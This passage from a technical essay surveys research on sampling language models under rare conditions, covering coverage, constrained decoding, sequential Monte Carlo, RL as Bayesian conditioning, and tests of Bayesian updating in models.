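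More training wouldn't help either. *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (Lin, Jaech and colleagues, 2021) considers texts made of a logical formula followed by true-or-false values that satisfy it. Checking a finished text is easy, but the right probability for the first value depends on which solutions exist. The paper proves that no model of reasonable size and speed can get all these next-token probabilities right, even to within a constant factor, however much data or computation went into finding its parameters. The proof needs a somewhat stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, namely NP ⊄ P/poly, because a trained model's parameters could store answers worked out in advance.

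Hidden text removes part of this difficulty. A model with a private scratchpad can choose two primes there, then print their product followed by the primes. Lin and colleagues prove that hidden text makes a model more expressive if it comes before the visible text, but not if it comes after. Models that reason before they answer can use their reasoning the same way. But a scratchpad mainly helps when the model chooses the problem. If the user supplies the number, the model still has to factor it.

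All these results based on P ≠ NP concern the worst case. They guarantee that some problems can't be solved by any polynomial-time method, but not that finding a proof or a research plan someone wants is one of those problems. Showing that typical cases are hard requires a stronger assumption, such as the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse on nearly all inputs. Multiplying two large primes is a leading candidate.

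### Coverage

Instead of searching again for every output, one can train the model to produce successes more often. This training has to find some successes to learn from, so it depends on coverage, meaning how much probability the model already gives to good outputs. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, measure it with a coefficient:

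C = the largest value, over all prompts and responses, of P_target(response) / P_model(response)

The target is the distribution that training aims for, and a large C means poor coverage. If the target is the true conditional distribution, each response that meets the condition is 1/p times as likely as it was before conditioning, so C is 1/p. Rejection sampling also needs 1/p draws on average to get one such response.

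Their target usually differs a little from the true conditional distribution. It maximizes reward minus a penalty for diverging from the original model, where a constant β sets the penalty's strength. This target multiplies each response's original probability by a factor proportional to e^(reward/β), so C cannot exceed e^(R/β), where R is the largest possible difference in reward. If passing earns a reward of 1 and failing earns 0, the target approaches the true conditional distribution as β shrinks to zero.

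Foster and colleagues prove that poor coverage is expensive for any algorithm that learns by drawing responses and asking for their rewards. Unless it asks about at least an eighth of all possible responses, in the worst case the number of draws is at least of the order of

min{C, e^(1/(2β)), e^(β²d/2)}

where d is the number of features that the training can adjust. The proof hides one good response among many bad ones. The algorithm can draw from the original model until the good response turns up, which takes about C draws. Or it can adjust the model in different directions and hope that one of them makes the response common, but the number of directions to try grows exponentially with d.

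The number of rewards needed can be much smaller. The paper's algorithm, SpannerSampling, draws many responses but collects rewards only for pairs whose features differ enough from those already scored. The number of rewards therefore doesn't depend on C, which could matter a lot if people or slow proof checkers provide them. The algorithm still needs many draws, though, even after training, because the finished system uses rejection sampling and may need about C draws for each answer.

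The theorem applies to a simplified kind of training, roughly like adjusting only a model's last layer. It also assumes that the algorithm learns about responses only by drawing them, which isn't the case when a user already has a good response and can show it to the model.

Working in steps can also help. Foster and colleagues show that, under further assumptions, an algorithm that explores token by token can rely on the coverage of single tokens instead of whole responses. Suppose a 20-bit condition splits into 20 steps, and half of the likely choices at each step can still lead to a text that meets the condition. Someone who could recognize those choices would need about two tries per step, or 40 in total, compared with about a million complete texts. But recognizing them also requires looking ahead to how the text is likely to turn out.

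### Base models given many tries

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured the coverage of real models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They gave base models and versions trained with reinforcement learning up to 1,024 tries at the same problems, and counted a problem as solved if any try succeeded. This measure is called pass@k, where k is the number of tries.

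The number of tries allowed can reverse the ranking of two models. If a base model solves each of two problems 10% of the time, and training changes this to 90% and 0%, the average success rate on one try rises from 10% to 45%. But with 256 tries at each problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only the first.

The paper's results for Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, show a milder version of this on competition mathematics problems that the training didn't use. The training method, GRPO, compares several answers to the same problem and makes the better ones more likely.

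| Model | Solved in one try | Solved within 256 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| After 150 training steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| After 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| After 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training nearly tripled the success rate on one try but slightly reduced the number of problems the model could solve at all. On another mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about 9 percentage points higher than its trained version with 128 tries. On a contest of 30 problems, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23, and the trained version solved 19, all among those 23.

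Yue and colleagues conclude that this kind of training makes good answers easier to draw without adding new ones. A possible reason is that rare correct answers seldom appear during training. In their comparison of training methods, the model answers each problem eight times per round. If it solves a problem once in a thousand tries, fewer than 1% of these groups of eight contain a correct answer, so there is usually nothing to reinforce. Meanwhile, the training makes other answers more likely and rare ones less likely.

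The paper's numbers don't fully support its claim that base models consistently do better. In the comparison of six training methods, three scored slightly higher than the base model at 256 tries on the competition problems, with 69.2% to 69.7% against 69.1%. On an easier benchmark, all six scored higher, by at most a little over one percentage point. The evidence for a loss of coverage comes more from the longer training runs and the larger gaps on other benchmarks.

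A wrong argument can also end in the right number, so the researchers read the solutions to the hardest problems that each model had solved. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems from a school-level set and, after they excluded an ambiguous case, for 5 of 6 from the contest. But one of the two solutions that the paper prints as correct contains two errors that cancel. It adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, then subtracts 805 instead of 905. The overall pattern was similar on programming problems, which are harder to pass by luck because the code has to satisfy a set of tests. However, among the 51 programming problems for which the paper lists results, the trained model solved one that its starting model didn't.

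By contrast, a model trained on solutions written by a stronger model did better than its base model at every number of tries. Like a good prompt, the stronger model's solutions supply something that the weaker model would rarely find by sampling.

These experiments reach about 10 bits of improbability, since 1,024 tries will usually reveal only what happens at least once in a thousand. They can't show whether a base model would solve a much harder problem once in a million tries, or what longer training of larger models can do, which Yue and colleagues leave open. Newsroom America reports that Claude has since helped a mathematician at Anthropic prove the Riemann hypothesis. Small models' results on contest problems in 2025 provide little evidence of how much of that ability came from later training.

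*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) disagrees with Yue and colleagues about training that follows a curriculum, which usually means moving from easier problems to harder ones. The theory of coverage is compatible with this position. If practice on easier problems raises the success rate on a hard one from one in a million to one in a hundred, the model finds correct answers to learn from after a few hundred draws.

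## What goes wrong when the conditional is only approximated?

The exact token-by-token rule requires calculating the chance of eventual success after every candidate token, which usually takes too long. Practical methods estimate that chance, ignore it, or train a model so that it no longer has to look ahead, and any of these shortcuts can reduce fidelity.

### Blocking tokens

The simplest method blocks every token after which no continuation could meet the condition. The model then samples from the remaining tokens in their original proportions, so it generates the text in a single pass and discards no drafts. Engineers use token blocking for database queries and other strictly formatted text because a parser (a program that checks text against a grammar) can quickly determine whether a half-written query can still become a valid one.

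Suppose a model starts a text with token *a* 90% of the time and with token *b* 10% of the time. Texts that start with *a* meet the condition 1% of the time, and texts that start with *b* meet it 90% of the time. Successful texts that start with *a* have a total probability of 0.009, and those that start with *b* have 0.09, so the true conditional starts with *b* 91% of the time. Blocking allows both tokens, since either can still lead to success, so it starts with *a* 90% of the time. Even if the rest of the text followed the true conditional, the output distribution would diverge from it by about 2.7 bits. Rejection sampling would give an exact sample after about ten draws.

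The distortion grows as the likely opening leads to success less often. If *a* led to success only once in a million tries, the true conditional would start about one text in 100,000 with it, but blocking would still start 90% of texts with it. Blocking also does little for a condition like "this proof is correct", because almost any unfinished proof could still turn into a correct one, which leaves almost nothing to block.

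In *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured the effect on Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight language model. When asked for a string of zeros and ones that ends in 1, the model produced one about 90% of the time. When they used blocking to impose a grammar that allows only 00000 and the five-digit strings that start with 1, only 30% of the outputs ended in 1. The model starts with 0 about half the time, and 00000 is then the only string the grammar allows. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) works out the same example for a model that gives every five-digit string of zeros and ones the same probability. Seventeen of these strings fit the grammar, so the true conditional probability of 00000 is 1/17, but blocking produces it with probability 1/2.

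Park and colleagues' remedy, ASAp, starts as ordinary blocking and adjusts its estimates after each text it writes. It records how much of the model's probability the parser ruled out along the way, and lowers the estimated chance of success for that text's openings. After it writes 00000 once, its estimate for the opening 0 drops sharply. The estimates provably converge to the true values, but this can be slow. The researchers drew 2,000 samples with each method on 36 problems, and on some of them ASAp had hardly improved by the end.

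Greater fidelity also didn't always produce more correct answers. On one programming problem, ASAp produced 1,588 correct programs and blocking produced 12. On another, where ASAp converged slowly, it produced 69 and blocking produced 363, because the distortion happened to favor the most likely output.

*Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) describes blocking and ASAp as versions of one algorithm that differ in how far they go back after an error. Blocking goes back one token, and ASAp returns to the beginning. The paper's method goes back a random distance, most often to a recent token where the model's probability was spread over several options. Going back further takes more computation but brings the output closer to the true conditional.

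### Writing many drafts at once

Sequential Monte Carlo writes many drafts in parallel and shifts computation toward the promising ones. Lew, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, proposed it as a way to control language models when prompts aren't reliable enough. The procedure repeats three steps:

1. Extend each draft by one token.
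2. Multiply each draft's weight by the change in its estimated chance of success. If something other than the original model chose the token, the weight also corrects for the difference.
3. Draw a new set of drafts from the current set, with probabilities proportional to their weights, and make the weights equal again. Strong drafts may appear several times in the new set, and weak ones tend to disappear.

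In the example with a and b, about 90 of 100 drafts start with a and 10 with b. If the estimates are correct, each a draft gets a weight of 0.01 and each b draft gets 0.9, so the weights total 0.9 for the a drafts and 9 for the b drafts. After the third step, about 91 of the 100 drafts start with b, which is the correct share.

A neural network can provide the estimates. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, train one by raising its scores on the beginnings of successful texts and lowering them on beginnings that its current scores favor. This requires some successful texts, and if rejection sampling can't supply them, the method uses weighted drafts from its own sampler.

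The test used a small model that writes simple stories and required a classifier to be more than 99% sure that the story was toxic. Rejection sampling could need hundreds of thousands of draws, so this is a condition of roughly 17 to 20 bits. Drawing complete stories from the original model and weighting them only at the end generally produced none that qualified. Resampling with the learned scores eventually gave nearly exact samples. Using the scores to choose each token did so with orders of magnitude fewer drafts, though the comparison leaves out the compute used to train the network.

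### When a few drafts take over

With a rare condition, a few drafts can end up with nearly all the weight. Statisticians measure this with the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

If one of 1,000 drafts has a weight of 1 and the others have 0.0001 each, the effective sample size is 1.2, so a weighted average over all 1,000 is hardly more reliable than a single draft.

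Resampling evens out the weights by copying drafts, but the copies all have the same beginning. Suppose one text in 1,024 has a good first half, and one in 1,024 continuations of a good first half meets the condition, for a total of 20 bits. A sampler that checks 1,000 drafts halfway will often find a single good one and replace all the others with copies of it. On average, about one of the copies then succeeds. Each half has more than a one-in-three chance of failing, so a success takes an average of two to three runs, or under 3,000 drafts, compared with about a million for rejection sampling. But a successful run usually yields only one distinct text, so a user who wants to see different ways of succeeding has to start again for each one.

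These savings depend on recognizing a good first half. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Loula, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) points out that without resampling, the number of drafts needed for a good approximation grows exponentially with the KL divergence of the target from the distribution that proposes the drafts. If the original model proposes them and the condition has 20 bits, about a million drafts are again needed.

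The paper's own system uses blocking to propose tokens, then corrects the distortion. At each step, it lowers a draft's weight according to how much of the model's probability the blocking removed. In the earlier example, drafts that start with *a* get an average weight of 0.01 and those that start with *b* get 0.9, which restores the right proportions. The system can also run slower checks on unfinished drafts, such as executing part of a program to see whether it crashes. The table shows average scores from 0 to 1, with ten drafts per problem.

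| Method | Planning goals | Molecule design | Data science code | Database queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.063 | 0.132 | 0.213 | 0.531 |
| Blocking | 0.086 | 0.189 | not used | 0.559 |
| Blocking with corrected weights | 0.083 | 0.228 | not used | 0.597 |
| Full system | 0.419 | 0.577 | 0.407 | 0.620 |

Correcting the weights helped a little with molecules and queries but made no significant difference to the planning task. Loula and colleagues conclude that the bias from blocking may be less severe in these areas than in ordinary prose. Blocking causes little distortion when the model rarely produces anything that would be blocked. In the data science task, the model already wrote grammatical Python so reliably that the researchers didn't use a grammar.

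Much of the full system's advantage comes from the extra checks. For the planning task, it simulates a known correct plan and tests whether the draft's goal matches the result, information the simpler methods never receive. But resampling also helped in every area except database queries. In three of the four areas, the full system did at least as well as a version without resampling that used ten times as many drafts.

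### Moving the search into training

Another option is to train a network to take over the search, as Kim and colleagues did with their substitute for Gemma. Researchers call this amortized inference because it spreads the computation used in training over every later use.

*GFlowNets for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (2023) explains the principle using an average over too many possibilities to list, such as the chance that a given opening leads to success. One can train a network to predict the outcome of each random try, using its squared error as the penalty. The average outcome is the prediction with the lowest expected penalty, so a well-trained network can estimate the chance of success in one pass.

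*Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (2023) trains a language model to sample from the difficult distribution directly. Its training method comes from generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, which learn to produce each output with a probability proportional to its reward. If the reward for a text is its original probability when it meets the condition and zero otherwise, a perfectly trained network samples from the true conditional. The network also takes the user's question as input, so it can generalize to questions not seen in training. *Proof Flow* (2024) applies the same idea to formal proofs, aiming to reduce the computation needed for each additional proof attempt.

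Rare conditions make these networks hard to train. If one text in a million succeeds, a network that always predicts failure has an average error of only one in a million, and 100,000 tries will probably include no success to correct it. But its predictions are useless for choosing tokens, because conditioning depends on the ratios between chances of success. An opening with a two-in-a-million chance should have its probability multiplied by twice as much as one with a one-in-a-million chance, and a network that predicts zero for both can't distinguish them. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows that no efficient algorithm can guarantee useful samples given only a limit on the absolute error of such predictions. GFlowNets face a similar difficulty, since their training has to find the few texts that earn a reward in an enormous space.

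### Reinforcement learning as conditioning

The training that Foster and colleagues analyze, which balances reward against a penalty for moving away from the original model, is also a form of conditioning. With r(x) for the reward of text x, π(x) for its original probability and β for the strength of the penalty, it tries to maximize

average reward − β × KL(trained model‖original model)

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows that the best possible model for this objective is

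target(x) = π(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof. Solving the formula for the reward gives

r(x) = β·ln[target(x)/π(x)] + β·ln Z

Substituting this into the objective cancels the original model's probabilities and leaves

objective = β·ln Z − β × KL(trained model‖target)

The first term is a constant, so maximizing the objective means bringing the trained model as close as possible to the target. In Bayesian terms, the original model is the prior and exp(r(x)/β) is the weight of evidence for each text. Hubinger and colleagues explain that a strong penalty makes this a modest update, while a very weak one amounts to treating the evidence as nearly certain.

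If success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns 0, the target multiplies the odds of success by exp(1/β) and keeps the relative probabilities of successful texts unchanged. With β = 1, the chance of meeting a 20-bit condition rises only from about one in a million to less than three in a million. Raising it to one half takes a β of about 0.07, and 99% takes about 0.054. A small enough β therefore brings the target as close to the exact conditional as desired, and the difficulty is reaching that target.

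When the condition is rare, training usually has no successes to reinforce, which may also explain Yue and colleagues' results. Even with 1,000 draws per update, a 20-bit condition yields a success in only about one update in a thousand. The penalty doesn't help, since it only keeps the model close to where it started.

Once training finds a success, it makes that text and similar ones more likely, so the next successes tend to resemble the first. The penalty should eventually bring back other kinds of success, but its effect is weak. If the target splits its successes evenly between two kinds and the trained model has lost one of them, the model diverges from the target by only about 1 bit. With β = 0.054, this lowers the objective by less than 0.04, while a single success earns a reward of 1. With no penalty, every mixture of successful texts earns the same reward, so the objective doesn't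 favor the original ratios.

This happens because the objective measures the divergence of the trained model from the target, which is small if the model produces only texts that are likely under the target. The divergence in the other direction is infinite if the model never produces a text that the target sometimes would. Zhao and colleagues estimated both divergences for PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on a softer version of the toxic story task. PPO's divergence from the target was 0.98 nats, the lowest of the six methods they compared. In the other direction, the divergence was 1.32 nats for PPO and 1.07 for their learned scores.

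The gap was larger when the model had to write 15 tokens that lead into a given 10-token ending. The divergence from the target to PPO was 14.1 nats, compared with 4.9 for a method that minimizes the divergence in this direction. That method also learned from exact samples, which were easy to produce in this task. The researchers let the model write 25 tokens and treated the last 10 as the condition, which makes the first 15 an exact sample given that ending. Any particular ending may be extremely rare, but no search is needed because the ending isn't chosen in advance. For the same reason, this sampling method doesn't work when someone wants a specific rare outcome.

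Hubinger and colleagues say that in practice, an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance from the original. In experiments they cite, models trained with the penalty earned more training reward at the same distance but did no better at what people actually wanted. Stopping early leaves the model somewhere between the original and the target, with no guarantee that it has kept the right ratios.

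Training can also use blocking. *GrammarRL* (2026) samples practice texts from the model under blocking, then updates the model using rewards for the complete texts and a KL penalty for drifting from the original model. This could make openings less likely if blocking tends to force them into bad endings.

### Small errors in long texts

A sampler that relies on estimated chances of success makes a small error at every token, and these errors can accumulate. Rohatgi and colleagues give an example with an alphabet of a, b and c, where the original model picks each letter equally often and the condition is that c never appears. In the true conditional distribution, a and b are equally likely at each position. If the estimated chance of success is 10% too high whenever the latest letter is a, the sampler picks a with probability 52.4%.

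This barely matters for one letter, but in a long text the share of a's becomes a reliable sign of the error. The difference can be measured by the total variation distance, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no outcomes in common. Here it is about 0.19 at 100 letters, 0.55 at 1,000 and 0.98 at 10,000. In general, Rohatgi and colleagues show that the distance grows at least in proportion to ε√H until it levels off, where ε is the relative error and H is the length.

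The estimates can also arrive too late. In another of their examples, the score of a partial text reflects everything except its last token. All candidates for the next token then get the same score, so the sampler behaves exactly like the original model. One step later, the scores do show whether that token was a mistake.

One repair, called VGB, lets the sampler delete tokens as well as add them. The weight for adding a token is the model's probability for that token times the score of the longer text, and the weight for deleting the last token is the current text's score. After a bad token, the scores of all continuations are low compared with the current score, so the sampler is more likely to go back. Errors in the intermediate scores cancel in the long run, because a score that is too high makes the sampler more likely to enter a partial text but also more likely to leave it. How often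 the sampler visits a complete text then depends only on the model's probability for that text and on the final check. VGB generalizes a random walk that Sinclair and Jerrum published in 1989 for counting and sampling problems.

If every score is within a constant factor of the truth and the final check is exact, VGB can come as close as desired to the true conditional. Each walk takes a number of steps that grows with the square of the text's length, H. But a walk may end on a complete text only about one time in H, so the total number of steps grows with the cube of the length. A modified version brings this back down to the square. Ignoring constants, a text of 1,000 tokens takes a billion steps with the basic version and a million with the modified one. Rejection sampling for a 20-bit condition also takes about a billion tokens, so the basic version would save little there, while the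 modified one could save a great deal. Neither version gets slower as the condition gets rarer, provided the scores stay accurate to within a constant factor, which is hard to achieve for a rare condition.

The guarantee is weaker if the scores are accurate only on average. The probability VGB assigns to a text is then not too far below the correct one for most of the texts that the true conditional would produce. The bound on the number of steps grows with the fifth power of the length in this case.

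VGB's gains in experiments were modest. When a small language model wrote test cases for a Python function, the error in the distribution of their lengths fell from 92 with ordinary token-by-token sampling to 70 with VGB. The mix of data types and the share of distinct outputs hardly changed. In the experiments, the sampler stopped as soon as it reached a complete text, which saves time but can introduce bias. Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge that most of VGB's benefits require more computation.

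### Sharpening the model's own preferences

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, try to improve a model's answers without any condition, checker or training. They raise the probability of every complete text to a power α greater than 1 and rescale, which shifts probability toward the texts that were already likely. With α = 2, a text that was three times as likely as another becomes nine times as likely.

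Many programs already do something similar at each token by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the model favors likely tokens. Karan and Du prove that this gives a different distribution because, like blocking, it doesn't look ahead. Suppose a model starts with *a* 40% of the time and then always ends the text the same way, and starts with *b* 60% of the time and then chooses among three equally likely endings. The text starting with *a* has a probability of 0.4, and the three starting with *b* have 0.2 each. Squaring these gives 0.16 for *a* and a total of 0.12 for *b*, so the sharpened distribution starts with *a* 57% of the time. Lowering the temperature instead squares the probabilities of the first token alone, which gives 0.16 and 0.36, so the 40% chance of starting with *a* falls to 31%.

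To sample from the sharpened distribution, the algorithm picks a random position in a draft, rewrites everything after it, and decides at random whether to keep the new version. The chance of keeping it rises with its probability under the sharpened distribution, with a correction for how likely the model was to propose it. The algorithm builds the text in blocks and repeats this process several times after adding each block.

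Karan and Du compared this sampling method with models trained by GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that Yue and colleagues also tested. Sampling from the base model nearly matched the trained models on MATH500 (mathematics problems) and could beat them on HumanEval (programming problems) and AlpacaEval (general requests). Unlike GRPO, it didn't reduce the variety of answers, and it did much better when each problem allowed several tries. These results support Yue and colleagues' view that such training mostly makes existing abilities easier to draw out. However, the models were small, with at most about 7 billion parameters, and the GRPO training had focused on mathematics, which may explain why it helped less on other tasks.

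In exchange, the method needs extra computation every time someone uses the model. With blocks of 100 tokens and ten rewrites per block, the model generates about 28,500 tokens to produce an answer of 1,000. If the block size stays the same, the number of generated tokens grows roughly with the square of the answer's length. Follow-up work in 2026 has tried to make the sampling more efficient. *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) guides the sampling with entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty, and cites Power-SMC, which combines sharpening with sequential Monte Carlo to reduce delay.

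Sharpening finds a rare success only if the model already gives that text a relatively high probability. Suppose a model writes one correct solution 2% of the time and spreads the rest evenly over 980 wrong ones. Squaring the probabilities and renormalizing raises the chance of a correct solution to 29%. But if the model splits the same 2% evenly over 20 correct solutions and the other 98% evenly over 98 wrong ones, squaring lowers the chance to 0.2%. Conditioning on correctness would give a correct solution every time in both cases, but it requires a way to recognize one.

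## Does good average prediction carry over to rare conditions?

An exact sampler reproduces the model's own conditional distribution, including any mistakes in it. Pretraining keeps a model's mistakes small on average over ordinary text, but texts that meet a one-in-a-million condition carry only a millionth of the weight in that average. A model could therefore predict very well overall and still be badly wrong whenever the condition holds.

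### Dividing the error by the probability

Let P be the true distribution of texts and M the model's distribution. KL(P‖M) measures the model's total error, and apart from a constant it is the quantity that pretraining tries to reduce. Suppose a condition A has true probability p, and the model gives it probability q. For any text that meets A, the ratio P(text)/M(text) is p/q times the ratio of the two conditional probabilities. Taking logarithms and averaging over all texts gives the chain rule:

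KL(P‖M) = KL(p‖q) + p × KL(P given A‖M given A) + (1 − p) × KL(P given not A‖M given not A)

The first term compares the two probabilities of the condition itself. None of the terms can be negative, so if the total error is ε, the second term is at most ε. Dividing by p gives

KL(P given A‖M given A) ≤ ε/p

With ε = 0.01 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits) and p = one in a million, the bound is 10,000 nats, which is too loose to guarantee anything useful. A model could match real text perfectly except when A holds, and then write gibberish by picking every token at random from a vocabulary of 100,000. If real text averages 2 nats of surprise per token, the model's error under A is about 9.5 nats per token, or 9,500 nats for a text of 1,000 tokens. Since A holds in only one text in a million, this adds 0.0095 nats to the average error, which is still within the target of 0.01.

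The first term also allows large errors. With a total error of 0.01 nats, the model could give the condition a probability of almost 1 in 100, or practically zero. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.01 nats under the condition would require a total below 0.00000001. Even a total of 0.01 nats is optimistic for a whole text, because the errors on individual tokens add up.

If p = 0, the condition drops out of the training loss. The true conditional is also undefined, because P(text)/p is zero divided by zero. The distribution of existing texts therefore doesn't determine what a textbook from the year 4000 contains. Hubinger and colleagues accept that if we know only that a model was trained on prediction, it could do anything outside its training distribution. They assume that it infers which state of the world would best explain the text so far, and predicts from there. The quality of the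 answer then depends on the information the model has. Given that Hubinger has left the San Francisco Bay Area, a model with little information about him might infer that he went home to his family, while one with the information that he grew up there might infer an earthquake.

The bound is a worst case, and real models don't learn a separate behavior for each condition. Almost any fifty-word prompt is far rarer than one in a million, yet models continue most such prompts sensibly because the words and topics are familiar. There are nearly 10^20 pairs of ten-digit numbers, so training can include only a tiny fraction of them, but a model that has learned to add can handle the rest. Whether a model does as well when conditioned on a world in which alignment research succeeded depends on how it generalizes, which the training loss doesn't measure.

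### When training gives probability to good rare outputs

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, study a less demanding goal than low KL divergence. Someone who can draw many outputs and check them doesn't need exact probabilities, only good coverage. The earlier coverage coefficient depends on the single worst response, but their measure, the coverage profile, is a share of texts:

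Cov_N = the probability that a text drawn from P is at least N times as likely under P as under M

If Cov_1000 is 0.02, the model gives 2% of real texts a thousandth of their true probability or less. Chen and colleagues show that about N draws are enough for best-of-n sampling when Cov_N is small, and that the method fails when Cov_N is large.

A low KL divergence gives only a weak guarantee of good coverage. The general bound is Cov_N ≤ KL/ln(N/e), where Cov_N is the share missed with N draws. With a divergence of 5 nats, the bound guarantees a missed share of at most 10% only when N reaches e^51, which is more than 10^22 draws. The divergence also tends to grow with the length of the text, which weakens the bound further.

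Actual coverage can be much better than this. Chen and colleagues prove that the model with the best next-token score on its training data can have good coverage even when its KL divergence is large. The logarithmic loss heavily penalizes a model for each training text it gives a tiny probability, so a model that does this to many texts that really occur can't have the best score. In their experiments on a graph reasoning task, the final KL divergence grew in proportion to the text's length while coverage stayed about the same. During training, however, coverage sometimes got worse as the divergence fell.

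One of their examples shows how little this helps with a rare condition. Suppose an event happens with probability p, and the training data is too small to include it. The best-fitting model gives it probability zero, which makes the KL divergence infinite. The coverage profile hardly changes because the model misses only a fraction p of outcomes, but a user who wants that event will never get it.

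Coverage has the same weakness as KL divergence, since it is also an average over ordinary texts. Suppose a share p of texts meets the condition and training leaves a share δ of all texts poorly covered. The poorly covered texts could then make up δ/p of those that meet the condition, or all of them if δ is at least p. Chen and colleagues assume that the training distribution already includes correct answers reasonably often. If 10% of its answers to a task are correct, their bound on the failure rate is ten times the poorly covered share, and by the same reasoning it would be a million times that share if only one answer in a million were correct.

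Chen and colleagues also prove that for some families of models with d parameters, training on n texts leaves a missed share at least on the order of d/n, even when N is very large. Bringing that share below one in a million would take around a million texts per parameter. This is another worst case, but the theory also assumes, generously, that some setting of the parameters matches the true distribution exactly. A model trained with ordinary stochastic gradient descent, the step-by-step method behind most training, can have worse coverage on long texts than the best-fitting model, though they show that rescaling the steps helps.

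### Do models update like Bayesians?

If a model infers hidden facts from a prompt, it should revise its probabilities as Bayes' theorem requires. In one sense, a left-to-right model always does this, because continuing a prompt is exact conditioning on its own distribution over texts. The tests check the stronger condition that the model treats statements as evidence about facts, so that the same evidence has a consistent effect wherever it appears.

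*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) uses sequences in which order carries no information, such as flips of a biased coin. Suppose a model is given 50 flips. It can predict the next flip directly, or generate some flips first and then predict the one after them. The generated flips contain no new information, so the average prediction over many generated sequences should equal the direct one. Statisticians call this the martingale property, and the predictions of any Bayesian who believes order is irrelevant must satisfy it.

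Falck and colleagues tested models from Llama-2-7B to GPT-4. When the models invented 25 flips, most passed, with GPT-4 the main exception. With 100 invented flips, more models drifted. In one test with numbers from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, and both models given a version about patients' symptoms and diseases also deviated. Falck and colleagues conclude that the models' learning from examples isn't Bayesian. But a Bayesian model could also fail the test if it allowed for the possibility that patterns change within a text, which is reasonable for a model of internet writing. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) finds that models update roughly correctly in simple cases, and attributes errors more to poor starting probabilities than to faulty updating.

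*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) tested base models with up to about 15 billion parameters on everyday topics. In one example, a speaker says they prefer "social observers", and the model is tested on whether their favorite author is Shakespeare or Jane Austen. The researchers measured how many times more probable the model rated that remark coming from an Austen fan than from a Shakespeare fan. Bayes' theorem requires the odds of Austen over Shakespeare to change by exactly that factor after the remark, so the researchers compared it with the actual change in the model's odds. They repeated this for 6,460 combinations.

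Larger models updated more consistently, with the correlation between required and actual shifts, measured in logarithms, rising from 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 to 0.74 for the largest Qwen 2.5. But every model updated too little. Perfect updating would give a slope of 1 for actual shifts against required ones. The slopes listed in the paper were between 0.30 and 0.48, and they were lower for less likely evidence. This matters for prompts that try to establish a rare condition through many pieces of evidence. At a slope of 0.48, evidence worth 20 bits shifts the odds by less than 10 bits, so a one-in-a-million hypothesis that should reach even odds stays below one in a thousand. The true shortfall may be smaller, since noise in the measured strength of the evidence would also flatten the slope.

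More recent models can do much better when they have time to work out the answer. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, first checked whether models' stated probabilities were consistent. If a model gives two mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, someone could sell it bets on both for a total of 1.10 and be sure of a profit, because at most one bet will pay out 1. The researchers then had models play Twenty Questions about animals and classify fictional proteins from experimental results. Because they had set the probabilities for the protein task, they could compute the correct answer and compare it with the model's.

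Models generally violated Bayes' theorem when they answered without reasoning. With reasoning, they calculated some of the protein probabilities exactly and stayed consistent over more than ten pieces of evidence. Those that could also run code closely approximated answers that have no simple formula. This shows that they can apply the theorem when they are given the starting probabilities and the reliability of each experiment, but for a text from an unlikely world, the model has to supply these numbers itself. The comparison also raises any probability below one in a million to one in a million, so it can't distinguish a 20-bit condition from a 40-bit one.

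### Measuring rare outputs without waiting for them

Researchers can also measure how much probability a model gives to a rare output. Sampling until the output appears takes too many runs of the model, so Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared methods that need fewer. They estimated how often small transformers with one, two or four layers would rank a given token as the most likely next token on random inputs. The target tokens had probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could run the model about 65,000 times. The researchers approximated the true probabilities with 4.3 billion runs, which produce the rarest targets only about four times.

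Their best methods used importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution, in which the target is more common, and then corrects for the change:

estimated probability = average of [original probability of input/new probability of input] × [1 if the target appears, 0 if not]

If inputs that trigger the target are a million times as common in the new distribution, each success counts as one millionth. If a tenth of the draws succeed, the estimate is then one in ten million. To find better inputs, Wu and Hilton used the model's gradients, which show how changing each input token would affect the target's score.

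The other approach splits the model's final internal activations into two uncorrelated parts and recombines parts from different inputs, which turns 65,000 real examples into 4.3 billion artificial ones. It can estimate a probability without finding any input that produces the rare output. It beat ordinary sampling but did worse than importance sampling. Still, searching for such inputs can be hopeless even when the probability is easy to estimate. If a model computed a cryptographic hash, which scrambles its input, nobody could find an input that gives a particular output, but treating the output as random would give a good estimate of that output's probability.

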